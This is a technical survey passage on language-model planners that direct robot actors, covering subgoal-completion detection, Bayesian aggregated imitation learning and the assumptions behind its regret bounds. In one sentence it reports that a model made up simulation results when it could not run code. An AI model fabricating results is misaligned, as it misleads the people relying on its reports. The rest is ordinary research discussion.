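Large models have made it practical to send the planner much of the history directly. *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?* (Chen, Fang and Liu, 2026) uses GPT-6 Astra as the planner on Dai and colleagues' benchmark. The model keeps nothing between calls, so each request contains whatever history the task needs, such as earlier images or a list of completed subgoals. The system succeeded in 79.1% of episodes, compared with 44.5% for the best earlier method that did not receive correct subgoals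 from the simulator. Chen, Fang and Liu tested only the full system, so the gain could come from the history, the stronger planner or the way the system detects completed subgoals. They also chose by hand which kind of history to send for each task.

### Detecting that a subgoal is complete

A list of completed subgoals is useful only if something can detect when a subgoal is complete. An option's stopping rule $\beta(s)$ depends on the state, which the actor may not see. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* that the actor must then recognize completion from its observations, or an external mechanism must detect it. Their guarantees assume that this external mechanism exists. The method of He and colleagues avoids the problem by stopping the actor after a fixed number of steps, but the planner then depends on the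 Reporter to learn whether the subgoal succeeded.

Hu and colleagues compared three stopping rules. On long tasks, the success rate was 43.5% when the planner estimated in advance how long the actor would need, 52.4% with a fixed timer and 57.4% with a success detector. The detector had access to the simulator's internal state, so a camera-based detector might do worse. On short tasks, the three success rates were within four percentage points of each other.

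They then added errors to the detector. An error rate of 10% did no harm, but at higher rates false reports of success were much more damaging than missed successes. This is partly because the detector checks repeatedly. If it misses a real success 30% of the time, it misses it at three checks in a row only 2.7% of the time. But if it wrongly reports success 30% of the time, the chance of at least one false report in five checks is 83%. Both figures assume independent errors, as in the experiment. Hu and colleagues warn that a real detector may make the same mistake at many consecutive checks, so missed successes could do more harm in practice.

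In Chen, Fang and Liu's system, a small vision-language model checks for completion after every 16 steps. It receives recent images and the image from the moment the planner issued the subgoal. If the robot has to pick up three identical cubes, the model can compare the scene during each pickup with the scene when that subgoal was issued. The large planner runs only when the small model reports completion or another specified event, which averaged 3.6 calls per episode. A false report enters the list of completed subgoals and can mislead every later call. Chen, Fang and Liu did not measure how often false reports occurred, but in one task they had the planner verify a reported button press before moving on.

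In *Green-VLA* (2026), the actor estimates the probability that it has finished, and a separate model checks the result only when this estimate is very high. In *Pixel* (2026), the outside model may answer "uncertain", and its instructions forbid it to infer completion from elapsed time. This rule addresses a weakness of timers, which can make a stuck robot look like one that has finished.

Another solution is to do without a completion signal. *$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026) regenerates the current subgoal at every inference step, using a record of what the robot has done. This needs more computation, and the planner still has to judge, if only implicitly, whether the previous subgoal is complete.

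The world can also change while the planner is running. Chen, Fang and Liu paused the simulator during each planner call. When they didn't, the actor used up its limit of 1,300 steps in most episodes before the planner responded. They have not tested scenes that change during planning, so the 79.1% applies only to scenes that stay fixed during that time.

### Hiding the wider task from the actor

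The actor can lack information too. In Dayan and Hinton's feudal system, the sub-managers never learn what the wider task is. A sub-manager need not even know at first what the commands it receives mean. It gradually learns from reward how to respond to each command, and the learned response becomes the command's meaning.

Hiding the wider task from the actor makes its learning problem smaller. If the wider task were part of the input, the actor would have to learn that the differences between tasks usually don't matter. Similarly, in MAXQ's taxi example, the agent could ignore the passenger while it learned to drive to a given square.

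A short command may leave out something the actor needs. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes a planner that repeatedly issues the command "grasp the screw" while the actor, which doesn't recognize the screw, picks up something else. The planner can command the actor to drop the wrong object, but repeating "grasp the screw" doesn't solve the problem. The paper suggests that a movement command such as "move up and left" would probably work.

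Dai and colleagues measured how much such details matter by giving two actors correct subgoals from the simulator. One received plain instructions such as "pick up the green cube", and the other also received the object's coordinates in the image. The first succeeded 49.6% of the time and the second 84.1%. In a task where identical containers cover the cubes, the rates were 33.1% and 98.8%, because the actor can't see which container hides the green cube. Both actors also received the instruction for the whole task, but not the history. Telling an actor the purpose of its subgoal does not help if it lacks a fact that only the planner remembers.

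More detailed subgoals also give the planner more chances to be wrong. When the task was to put cubes in a bin, a smaller model that produced its own subgoals reached 77.6% with plain instructions and 52.0% with coordinates. Across all tasks, however, the same model did slightly better with coordinates, at 32.7% versus 29.0%.

An actor without information about the wider task also can't detect when its subgoal has become pointless. If someone else has already made the tea, it will still fetch the pot. It also can't flag a subgoal that is harmless alone but dangerous as part of the plan, so a level with access to the whole plan has to check for this. For simpler problems, the planner can include the task's requirements in the subgoal, as it did when it named the door or the shelf, but it has to identify in advance which details will matter.

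## The Planner-Actor-Reporter model of language-model agents

In the worn-gripper example, the planner kept an explicit probability for each possible condition of the gripper. A language model has no such list of probabilities. It predicts the text that follows its prompt. He et al. prove that, with the right training data, a perfect predictor recommends subgoals by mixing the advice of several experts. Each expert knows one possible combination of world and actor, and that expert's advice is weighted by the probability of that combination given the prompt.

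### The parts and one episode

The Planner and the Actor share one set of physical states, but only the Actor observes them. The Reporter turns state $s$ into text $o$ with probability $\mathbb{O}(o \mid s)$, and the Planner bases its decisions on that text. The Planner's actions are subgoals in ordinary language, so "grasp the teapot" and "grasp the teapot by the handle" are different actions. Each subgoal lasts exactly $H_a$ of the Actor's steps, whether or not the Actor achieves it.

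The Actor is already trained and does not change. It can be a learned policy or a library of hand-programmed skills. The hidden quantity is again $z = (T, \mu)$, the world's dynamics and the Actor's policy, and He and colleagues assume that it has finitely many possible values. For example, two possible kitchens and three possible Actors give six possible values of $z$.

The Planner's reward depends on the task and on the Reporter's text, not directly on the state. If the Reporter wrongly writes that the teapot is on the shelf, the Planner still receives the reward.

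Suppose the task is to move the teapot to the shelf, and an episode allows five subgoals. The prompt contains the full record of earlier episodes, then the new task, then the first report, "the teapot is on the stove". The language model outputs "grasp the teapot". The Planner can use this subgoal or substitute its own, for example to explore. Here it uses the model's subgoal. The Actor runs for its $H_a$ steps, but the teapot slips, and the next report is again "the teapot is on the stove". The Planner adds the subgoal and the report to the prompt and queries the language model again. If a second grasp succeeds, lifting, moving and releasing the teapot take the remaining three subgoals.

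In symbols, the recommendation is

$$g \sim \mathrm{LM}(\cdot \mid \mathcal{H}, \omega, \tau),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the record of earlier episodes, $\omega$ the task, and $\tau$ the reports and subgoals of the current episode so far. The failed grasp stays in the record. With the earlier success rates of 0.9 for a sound gripper and 0.4 for a worn one, and a Reporter that makes no mistakes, the failure raises the probability of a worn gripper from 0.2 to 0.6, and the success lowers it to 0.4. If the other subgoals reveal nothing about the gripper, an ideal planner starts the next episode from 0.4.

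### The assumed training data

Each sample in the training data comes from one value of $z$. Someone attempts a series of tasks there, picking subgoals by a *behaviour policy* $\pi^b$ that need not be any good. At every step, an expert who knows $z$ writes down the subgoal $g^*$ that would have been best. The expert's note has no effect on events, because the world responds to the subgoal that was actually tried. One step of the data therefore has probability

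$$\pi^*_z(g^* \mid \tau, \omega)\;\, \pi^b(g \mid \tau, \omega)\;\, P_z(s' \mid s, g)\;\, \mathbb{O}(o' \mid s').$$

The factors are the expert's label, the subgoal tried, the world's response and the new report. The language model learns to predict the label from the record of what happened, which does not include $z$.

He and colleagues suggest that expert text could come from sites such as Wikipedia. An article on making tea contains sensible subgoals, but nobody wrote it in response to a particular robot's failures. The assumed data look more like logs of robots at work, annotated by specialists who know each robot well.

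### Why a perfect predictor mixes experts

With unlimited data of this kind, a model that minimizes its prediction error outputs the true probability of each label given the prompt. Splitting that probability by the value of $z$ gives

$$\mathrm{LM}(g \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_z P(g^* = g \mid \text{prompt}, z)\, P(z \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_z \pi^*_z(g \mid \tau, \omega)\, P(z \mid \text{prompt}).$$

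The first equality is the law of total probability. The second holds because an expert who knows $z$ does not need earlier episodes, so the label depends only on the task and the current episode. This completes the proof. He and colleagues call the result **Bayesian aggregated imitation learning**, or BAIL.

The weights follow from Bayes' rule:

$$P(z \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(z) \prod P_z(\text{next report} \mid \text{reports and subgoals so far in that episode}),$$

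where the product covers every report in the prompt. The behaviour policy drops out because it is the same for every $z$, so only the consequences of a subgoal are evidence, and the choice of subgoal is not.

Ordinary text often breaks this condition. People who describe what they did in their own kitchen usually acted on what they knew about it, so their choices are evidence about the kitchen. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show that a model trained on such records can go wrong when it has to act. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize, and the demonstrator knows which and always opens it. A model trained on these demonstrations opens a box at random, so its chance of finding the prize is one half. But it then predicts the prize with certainty, because the opened box always held the prize in the data.

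The problem is smaller but remains when experts sometimes make mistakes. Suppose the probabilities of $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 0.7 and 0.3, and each expert picks the right subgoal 95% of the time and the other expert's subgoal otherwise. If the model happens to pick the subgoal that suits $z_2$, the probability it assigns to $z_2$ rises from 0.3 to 0.89 before the Actor has moved. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about their hidden causes. The data that He and colleagues assume already include this correction. Ortega and colleagues also note that the error matters less when the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden facts anyway.

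### Whether real language models update this way

The proof applies to any perfect predictor, whatever its architecture. For real language models, He and colleagues rely on a theory of *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. *Everything Is Prediction* gives the theory's general form, in which, if training text is a mixture over hidden "concepts", predicting the next word amounts to inferring the concept from the prompt and averaging over any remaining uncertainty about it.

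This theory makes testable predictions. Swapping two completed episodes in the prompt should make no difference, because the weights are a product over episodes. The expected value of a belief after the next report should also equal its current value, which is called the martingale property. For example, if the probability of $z_1$ is 0.7, and the next report will either raise it to 0.9 or lower it to 0.5, then the two reports must be equally likely. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts 2024 work that found that language models violate this property even in controlled tests on simple synthetic data. *Position* (2026), which argues for Bayesian methods in coordinating agents, adds that these tests are sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

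Studies of the updates themselves are more favourable. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that language models broadly follow Bayes' rule on flips of a biased coin, and that most of their errors come from poor starting beliefs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models' updates in a persuasion game correlated moderately with correct updates, while small models' updates correlated more weakly. The deviations persisted even when the prompt told the models to use Bayes' rule. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found roughly Bayesian updates that got worse over long interactions. This decline is a particular problem for BAIL, because its prompt grows with every episode.

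Performance depends heavily on whether the model can reason before it answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), models had to identify a fictional protein from a series of experiments, with all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. Without reasoning, their final probability for the correct protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, their beliefs were nearly exact, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent throughout. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run code, but matched the ideal agent when it could.

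These results support the claim that a current planner can track $z$, but they are weaker evidence for BAIL. Filbry and colleagues measured the probabilities that models stated, whereas BAIL concerns the probabilities with which a model recommends subgoals. Their prompts also contained the exact likelihoods, which a planner in an unfamiliar kitchen lacks. Finally, a model that writes out and applies Bayes' rule is not using the mechanism in the proof, in which the updating is implicit in predicting the next subgoal.

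### What informed experts never demonstrate

BAIL can choose badly even with a perfect belief. Suppose subgoal A is a grip that works only with one gripper model ($z_1$), B is a grip that works only with another ($z_2$), and C is a slower lift that works with both. The planner assigns probability 0.7 to $z_1$ and 0.3 to $z_2$.

| Subgoal | Reward in $z_1$ | Reward in $z_2$ | Expected reward | Probability under BAIL |
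|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The expert for $z_1$ always picks A and the expert for $z_2$ always picks B, so BAIL earns $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$, which is less than always picking C or always picking A would earn. BAIL beats C only when the probability of one gripper exceeds about 0.95. The labels never include C because it is the best choice only for someone who doesn't know which gripper the robot has, and the experts who wrote the labels did know.

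The same goes for gathering information. Suppose the planner could first order a test that lowers the reward by 0.05 and reveals the gripper. Testing and then choosing the right grip yields a reward of 0.95, the highest of any plan. But neither expert needs the test, so BAIL never recommends it.

This limitation applies only to uncertainty about $z$. In He and colleagues' model, the experts know $z$ but rely on the Reporter for the state, as the Planner does. An expert who isn't sure whether the gripper holds the pot will therefore ask for a second look when that is worthwhile, and a model can learn this behavior from the expert's labels.

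Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that a student who imitates a better-informed teacher learns the average of the teacher's choices over everything the student can't observe. In one of their examples, the first of four doors gives a reward of 1 to anyone who enters a code. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The student learns to open one of those three at random, for an average reward of about −0.67, although learning the code would have given it 1.

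Averaging can also make an agent move back and forth needlessly. In another of their examples, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the agent starts in the middle. The teacher walks straight to the goal. The student, who can't see that far, moves left or right at random at each step until it sees an end. If each end is ten cells away and the student sees one cell ahead, it takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 19 if it picks a direction and turns back if necessary. A BAIL planner has the same problem when the reports don't distinguish the possible values of $z$, because it draws from the mixture again at each step.

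Mixing experts can help the planner learn, however. Ortega and colleagues point out that drawing from the mixture is the same as drawing a value of $z$ from the belief and then acting as if it were true. This is Thompson sampling, an established way to learn by trial and error. If the planner repeatedly chooses between A, B and C and observes the reward, its first choice reveals the gripper, and every later choice earns 1. From the fifth choice onward, BAIL has earned more in total than it would have by always choosing C. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) proves a related result: if the history eventually reveals the hidden context, imitators that train on situations they bring about can nearly match the expert's average performance. Mixing therefore loses the most reward when the planner gets only one try, or when its subgoals don't help to tell the possible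 values of $z$ apart.

One solution is to learn from a teacher who is as uncertain as the student. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, studied models that recommend one of three flights to a user with unknown preferences. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had trained one model on the user's true choices and another on the recommendations of a Bayesian assistant that had to infer the preferences. The model trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on the true choices. This gap fits the argument above, because the true choices resemble the labels of an expert who knows $z$. However, the experiment was not designed to test hedging.

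Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a Bayesian teacher that always asked the question whose answer it expected to be most informative. The model's success rate at working out hidden logic circuits rose from 0% to 93%. The skill did not carry over to a type of task the model had not been trained on.

Alternatively, the student can learn partly from reward. Weihs and colleagues have the student imitate the teacher only where it can reproduce the teacher's choices, and learn from reward elsewhere. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses the demonstrations to infer the teacher's reward, so that the student can plan for it under its own uncertainty.

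### The language model as a simulator

In the first of two extensions, the Planner asks the language model to predict reports instead of subgoals. It supplies a series of random subgoals, has the model write the report that would follow each one, and repeats this many times. It then computes the best policy for these simulated episodes, using a reward that the user specifies. He and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model again produces a mixture:

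$$P_{\mathrm{LM}}(o_h \mid o_1, \mathrm{do}(g_{1:h-1})) = \sum_z P_z(o_h \mid o_1, \mathrm{do}(g_{1:h-1}))\, P(z \mid \mathcal{H}).$$

The "do" marks the subgoals as interventions, so they are not themselves evidence about $z$.

Mixing predictions avoids the problem with mixing choices. In the gripper example, A succeeds in 70% of the simulated episodes and B in 30%, while C earns 0.9 in all of them, so the Planner picks C. If the test is available, testing first earns 0.95 in the simulated episodes. But the Planner optimizes only the current episode and would not give up reward for information that becomes useful only in later ones, so He and colleagues still add exploration.

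This extension needs no expert labels, but it needs accurate predictions for many more situations, including the results of poor subgoals. It also takes more computation. With 20 possible subgoals at each of five steps, there are 3.2 million possible sequences, so random sampling would rarely find a good plan. He and colleagues suggest search methods such as Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the more promising sequences.

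### Several actors

The second extension, by He and colleagues, gives one Planner several Actors. *Multi-Agent Embodied AI* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual model of a cooperating team, in which each agent acts on its own partial observations. In the extension, the central Planner receives the reports and assigns every subgoal, so the Actors don't need to guess what their teammates know. The hidden quantity now includes the policies of all the Actors, so three Actors with ten possible policies each make 1,000 combinations.

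The Planner prompts the language model once for each Actor, and the joint recommendation is a product of separate mixtures:

$$\prod_{k} \Bigl( \sum_z \pi^*_{z,k}(g_k \mid \tau, \omega)\, P(z \mid \text{prompt}) \Bigr).$$

Robots can fail to coordinate if each draws its own value of $z$. Suppose two robots must lift a table together, and the expert for $z_1$ sends both to the left side while the expert for $z_2$ sends both to the right. With a belief of 0.7 in $z_1$ and 0.3 in $z_2$, the robots end up on different sides $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$ of the time, even though each expert always sends them to the same side. Drawing one value of $z$ for both robots would prevent this.

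### How current agents compare

The robots that Hu and colleagues tested in 2026 fit the model well when a timer ends each subgoal. Their planner writes instructions for a separate, fixed action model, and its notes from earlier episodes serve as the history $\mathcal{H}$. The Reporter fits less well because the planner works from a camera image instead of text. The proof of BAIL would still hold with images as observations, since it uses only the observations' probabilities.

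In Chen, Fang and Liu's system, GPT-6 Astra depends on its prompt for the history, as the Planner does in He and colleagues' model. But a completion detector, rather than a timer, ends each subgoal. The detector's errors affect the state of the world when each subgoal ends, so $z$ would have to include the detector. He and colleagues' model also assumes that nothing changes while the Planner decides, which is true of the paused simulator but not of a real kitchen.

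Web agents are a closer match for the Reporter, because much of a web page is already text. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, the best format for a plan seemed to depend on which model executed it. The model of He et al. can represent this, because it treats every wording as a separate action and the executor's policy as part of $z$. However, an executor that remembers earlier instructions fits the model only if the state includes its memory. The same applies to the action model in Gemini Robotics 1.5, which can reason before it moves, unless that reasoning depends only on the current state and instruction.

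The training assumptions are the hardest to match to current planners. These planners learn from general text rather than robot logs with expert labels, and one also trained on reward for completed tasks could learn to choose C. Success rates alone can't show whether a planner follows BAIL. A more direct test would offer the planner a safe subgoal that no informed expert would choose, which BAIL predicts it will never pick.

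## What the regret theorems guarantee and what they assume

In the gripper example, the planner's first grip revealed which gripper the robot had, so mixing the experts' advice lost reward only briefly. The loss can last much longer if the subgoal that most experts recommend reveals nothing. He and colleagues measure it as **regret**, the total expected reward that the Planner gives up over $T$ episodes compared with the best policy for the true $z$:

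$$\mathrm{Reg}_z(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\bigl[ J_z(\pi^*_z, \omega^t) - J_z(\pi^t, \omega^t) \bigr].$$

Here $J_z(\pi, \omega)$ is the expected reward from one episode of task $\omega$ under policy $\pi$. The policy $\pi^*_z$ is the best one for a planner that knows $z$, and $\pi^t$ is the one the Planner follows in episode $t$. The average loss per episode tends to zero if regret grows more slowly than $T$, but stays near a positive constant if regret grows in proportion to $T$.

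### An example where imitation learns too slowly

Suppose a robot can put a teapot on the counter or on a high shelf. The counter always earns 0.5. The shelf earns 1 if the pot stays there and 0 if it falls. There are $N$ equally likely kitchens. In kitchen 1 the pot always stays on the shelf, while in every other kitchen $i$ it stays with probability $p_i = 0.5(1 - i/N)$, which is less than one half. The expert for kitchen 1 therefore picks the shelf, and every other expert picks the counter.

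Now put the robot in kitchen 1. A planner that follows BAIL, the mixture of experts weighted by belief, tries the shelf with probability $1/N$. If it uses the counter instead, the result would have been the same in every kitchen, so its belief doesn't change and the next episode begins exactly like the last. The probability that it never tries the shelf is $(1 - 1/N)^T$, and in that case it loses 0.5 in every episode. Hence

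$$\mathrm{Reg}_{z_1}(T) \ge 0.5\,T\,(1 - 1/N)^T.$$

This bound is about 1.74 with 10 kitchens and 10 episodes, and about 18.3 with 100 of each. As long as $N = T$, it stays near $0.18\,T$, which is the linear regret that He and colleagues report. But with 10 kitchens and 100 episodes, it is only about 0.001. Regret is therefore linear across a family of problems in which the number of kitchens grows with the number of episodes, not in any single problem.

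A lower bound of 0.001 doesn't prove that the regret is small, since it counts only the runs in which the robot never tries the shelf. In this example, we can calculate the full regret. After $k$ successful tries, the odds against kitchen 1 are $\sum_{i \ge 2} p_i^k$ to 1, and this sum is also the expected number of episodes at the counter before the next try. Summing over all $k$ shows that the robot uses the counter at most $\sum_{i \ge 2} 1/(1 - p_i)$ times on average, no matter how long it runs. This limit is about 11.6 with 10 kitchens and 136 with 100, so the expected total regret never exceeds about 5.8 and 68, respectively.

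This example adapts one from *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which makes the same point about ordinary Thompson sampling. The paper's remedy shifts the belief towards models that predict high rewards. Here, that would make the robot try the shelf early.

The example also depends on considering the worst kitchen. If all 100 kitchens are equally likely, the 18.3 lost in kitchen 1 adds only 0.18 to the average over kitchens. He et al. note that Lee et al. had already bounded this average for a similar model without added exploration. The theorem of He et al. holds for each $z$ separately, which is more useful to someone who owns one particular robot.

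### Exploring in a fraction of the episodes

In the remedy proposed by He and colleagues, the Planner makes a random choice at the start of each episode. With probability $\epsilon$ it follows a separate exploration policy for the whole episode, and otherwise it follows the language model.

Exploration helps only if the resulting reports differ between the possible values of $z$. The squared Hellinger distance measures how much two distributions differ:

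$$D^2(P, Q) = 1 - \sum_x \sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}.$$

The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. An exploration policy is $\eta$-*distinguishable* if, for every two different values of $z$, the distributions of records from one exploratory episode are at least $\eta$ apart by this measure. In the earlier example, the sound and worn grippers have success rates of 0.9 and 0.4. With perfect reports, the distance between them is 0.155 after one grasp per episode and 0.286 after two. With the example's imperfect Reporter, the distance after one grasp is 0.108.

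The proof bounds the regret from exploratory episodes and from other episodes separately. An exploratory episode loses at most $H$, the largest total reward for an episode of $H$ steps, so exploration adds at most $HT\epsilon$ to the regret on average. In the other episodes, the Planner loses reward only when it draws advice from an expert for the wrong $z$. The loss at each step is therefore at most $H$ times the probability the Planner assigns to wrong values of $z$.

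Exploration reduces that belief. If the true value is $z$, then on average each exploratory episode multiplies the square root of the likelihood ratio between a wrong value and the true one by at most $1 - \eta$. From this, He and colleagues show that after $n$ exploratory episodes, with high probability,

$$P(\text{wrong } z \mid \text{prompt}) \le \frac{2 \log(c\,|\mathcal{Z}|\sqrt{T})}{\eta\, n}.$$

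Here $|\mathcal{Z}|$ is the number of possible values of $z$, and $c$ is the largest ratio between the prior probabilities of any two of them. After $t$ episodes, $n$ is about $\epsilon t$. Summing over all steps and episodes gives a loss of roughly $H^2 \log(c|\mathcal{Z}|\sqrt{T})/(\eta\epsilon)$, apart from another logarithm. More exploration raises the first part of the regret and lowers the second. The two are equal when

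$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{H \log(c\,|\mathcal{Z}|\sqrt{T})}{T\eta}},$$

which gives the theorem for a perfectly trained system:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_z(T) \le \tilde{O}\left( H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{T}{\eta} \log(c\,|\mathcal{Z}|\sqrt{T})} \right).$$

The $\tilde{O}$ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors. The formulas give the following figures for $H = 5$, 100 equally likely values of $z$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The last column also leaves out these factors, and the total reward in an episode is at most 5.

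| Episodes | Exploration rate | Exploratory episodes | Bound on regret per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 635 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 2,146 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.024 | 24,000 | 0.12 |

Below about 380 episodes, the formula gives a probability greater than 1, so the guarantee applies to agents that repeat similar work thousands of times with the same Actor.

The printed Algorithm 1 contains an error, which also appears in the published conference version. The Planner draws a switch that equals 1 with probability $\epsilon$, then follows the language model if it is 1 and explores if it is 0. The surrounding text, the proof and Algorithm 2 have these two actions the other way round. A programmer who copied Algorithm 1 as printed would explore in 79% of the 10,000 episodes instead of 21%, and in nearly all episodes of longer runs, so regret could grow linearly.

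The other slip is in a lemma about how quickly exploratory episodes accumulate. The printed proof derives a term proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ and then drops it. Since $\epsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, that term would make the bound linear in $T$. A standard Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a count of random events falls far below its average, removes the term, so the theorem still holds.

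The same assumptions allow a much better schedule, in which the Planner explores for the first 150 episodes and then always follows the language model. From then on, its expected belief in wrong values of $z$ is at most $99\,e^{-15} \approx 0.00003$. Its total regret over 10,000 episodes is at most about 760, whereas the bound for random exploration is about 10,700 even without the hidden factors. Both this schedule and the formula for $\epsilon$ require a known $\eta$. Spreading exploration over the whole run makes more sense if $z$ might change, but the theorem assumes that $z$ is fixed.

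He et al. prove similar bounds for their two extensions. When the language model simulates reports instead of recommending subgoals, the regret bound shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, and the exploration rate for 10,000 episodes drops from 0.21 to 0.10. With $K$ Actors, both the rate and the bound increase by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, not counting the effect of the larger number of possible values of $z$.

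### What imperfect training adds

The second main theorem covers a language model and a Reporter that learned from finite data:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_z(T) \le \tilde{O}\left( H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{T}{\eta} \log(c\,|\mathcal{Z}|\sqrt{T})} + H^2\, T\, \Delta \right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{Rep}}^2}{\eta\lambda_R} + \frac{2\Delta_{\mathrm{Rep}}}{\lambda_R} + \lambda_S\, \Delta_{\mathrm{LM}}.$$

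$\Delta_{\mathrm{LM}}$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{Rep}}$ are the average errors of the language model and the Reporter on their training distributions. $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_R$ measure how well the training data cover what happens in use. A larger $\lambda_S$ or a smaller $\lambda_R$ means worse coverage.

The new term is linear in $T$. If $H = 5$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, it adds 0.25 per episode. Over 10,000 episodes it totals 2,500, still well below the first term, but after about 215,000 episodes it exceeds the first term. Experience can't reduce it, because the weights of both models stay fixed during use. Once $\Delta$ reaches $1/H$, which is 0.2 here, the bound guarantees nothing because it exceeds the largest regret any agent could have.

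Other analyses of language-model agents contain a similar term. *SAIR* (2026) uses a language model to adjust the computing resources of machine-learning pipelines. Its regret bound is the loss from exploration plus a loss for every round in which the model fails to choose well. This second loss is linear in the number of rounds. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) studies agents that learn from verbal feedback. An approximation error of $\delta$ per step adds a term proportional to $\delta T$. An error of $\Delta$ in the component that checks hypotheses against feedback adds a term linear in $T$ with a coefficient of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$, so even a 1% error could matter a good deal.

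The theorem also requires $T \le T_p$, where $T_p$ is the number of episodes in each training record. A guarantee for $T = 10{,}000$ episodes therefore needs training records of at least 10,000 episodes, and each record must use a single kitchen and a single Actor throughout. By the last episode, the prompt contains about 100,000 tasks, reports and subgoals.

### Premises about the possible worlds

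The theorem assumes that $z$ takes finitely many values, but grippers wear gradually, so their success rates can take any value in a range. A grid can approximate that range, and a fine one raises the bound only slightly because the bound depends on the number of values only through its logarithm. Going from 100 to a million values raises the exploration rate for 10,000 episodes from 0.21 to 0.30 if $\eta$ stays the same. But a finer grid also makes neighbouring values harder to tell apart. For success rates of 0.50 and 0.60, the distributions of one grasp's outcome are about 0.005 apart, while for 0.50 and 0.51 they are only about 0.00005 apart. And if the true value lies between grid points, no candidate is exactly right, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

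**Prior coverage.** The theorems assume that no possible value has a much lower prior probability than another. He et al. argue that a planner can ignore a scenario with negligible prior probability because it almost never happens. However, the prior reflects how often a scenario appears in the training data, and a robot that is rare there may be the only one its owner has. Still, a low prior requires only moderately more exploration. If the most common value is a million times as likely as the rarest, the exploration rate for 10,000 episodes rises from 0.21 to at most 0.34. But if a value has a prior of zero, as with an Actor unlike any in the training data, no evidence can ever raise its probability.

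The distinguishability premise requires one exploration policy to separate every pair of possible values. In the example that motivates exploration, kitchens 2 and 3 differ so little that with 100 kitchens and 100 episodes, the formula gives an exploration probability of about 105, which is impossible. The planner doesn't need to tell these two kitchens apart, because the counter is the best subgoal in both. The proof still works if it requires distinguishability only between values with different best policies. The exploration probability then falls to 0.68, because kitchen 1 is at least 0.3 away from every other kitchen. If the robot tries the shelf eight times in kitchen 1 and succeeds each time, its belief that it is in kitchen 1 rises from 1% to 96%.

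Merging values of $z$ doesn't help when an important difference shows up only after a rare sequence of subgoals. If two values differ only after one of the 3.2 million sequences in the earlier example with 20 subgoals, random exploration has an $\eta$ of at most about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, and the formula gives a probability below 1 only after more than 200 million episodes. The theorem allows any exploration policy, so a designer could replace random exploration with a short series of tests for the likely differences.

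Leaving the choice of tests to the language model is riskier. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but their stated intent to explore did not track the information they gained. The relationship became positive when the models had a tool that measured statistical uncertainty.

### Premises about the training data

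The factor $\lambda_S$ must be large enough that no prompt is more than $\lambda_S$ times as likely in use as in training, whatever policies the Planner follows. The training data must therefore cover whole histories, which is far more demanding than covering every state or subgoal. With 20 possible subgoals, some sequence of $n$ choices has a probability of at most $20^{-n}$ in the training data, but a Planner could always choose it. So $\lambda_S$ must be at least $20^n$, which is about $10^{13}$ after ten choices. The bound then guarantees something only if the language model's average error is below about $2 \times 10^{-14}$.

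He et al. reply that varied behaviour and enough samples can achieve coverage. More samples reduce $\Delta_{\mathrm{LM}}$ but leave $\lambda_S$ unchanged, since it compares two probability distributions. A better reply is that the proof uses coverage only for the histories that this particular Planner produces. If the training data came from a similar planner, the ratio could be close to 1 for each episode. Even then, the ratio compounds, so 1.1 per episode becomes about 13,800 after 100 episodes. A language model may still generalize well to prompts unlike its training data, but the theorem does not imply that it will.

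The requirement for the Reporter is weaker. Every physical state must have a probability of at least $\lambda_R$ in its training data. With a million possible states, $\lambda_R$ can't exceed one in a million. The Reporter's whole average error might fall on one rare state, so keeping its part of $\Delta$ below 0.2 would require an average error below $10^{-7}$. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, this takes on the order of $10^{14}$ examples, ignoring constants. Assuming that similar states produce similar errors would reduce this number, but the theorem makes no such assumption.

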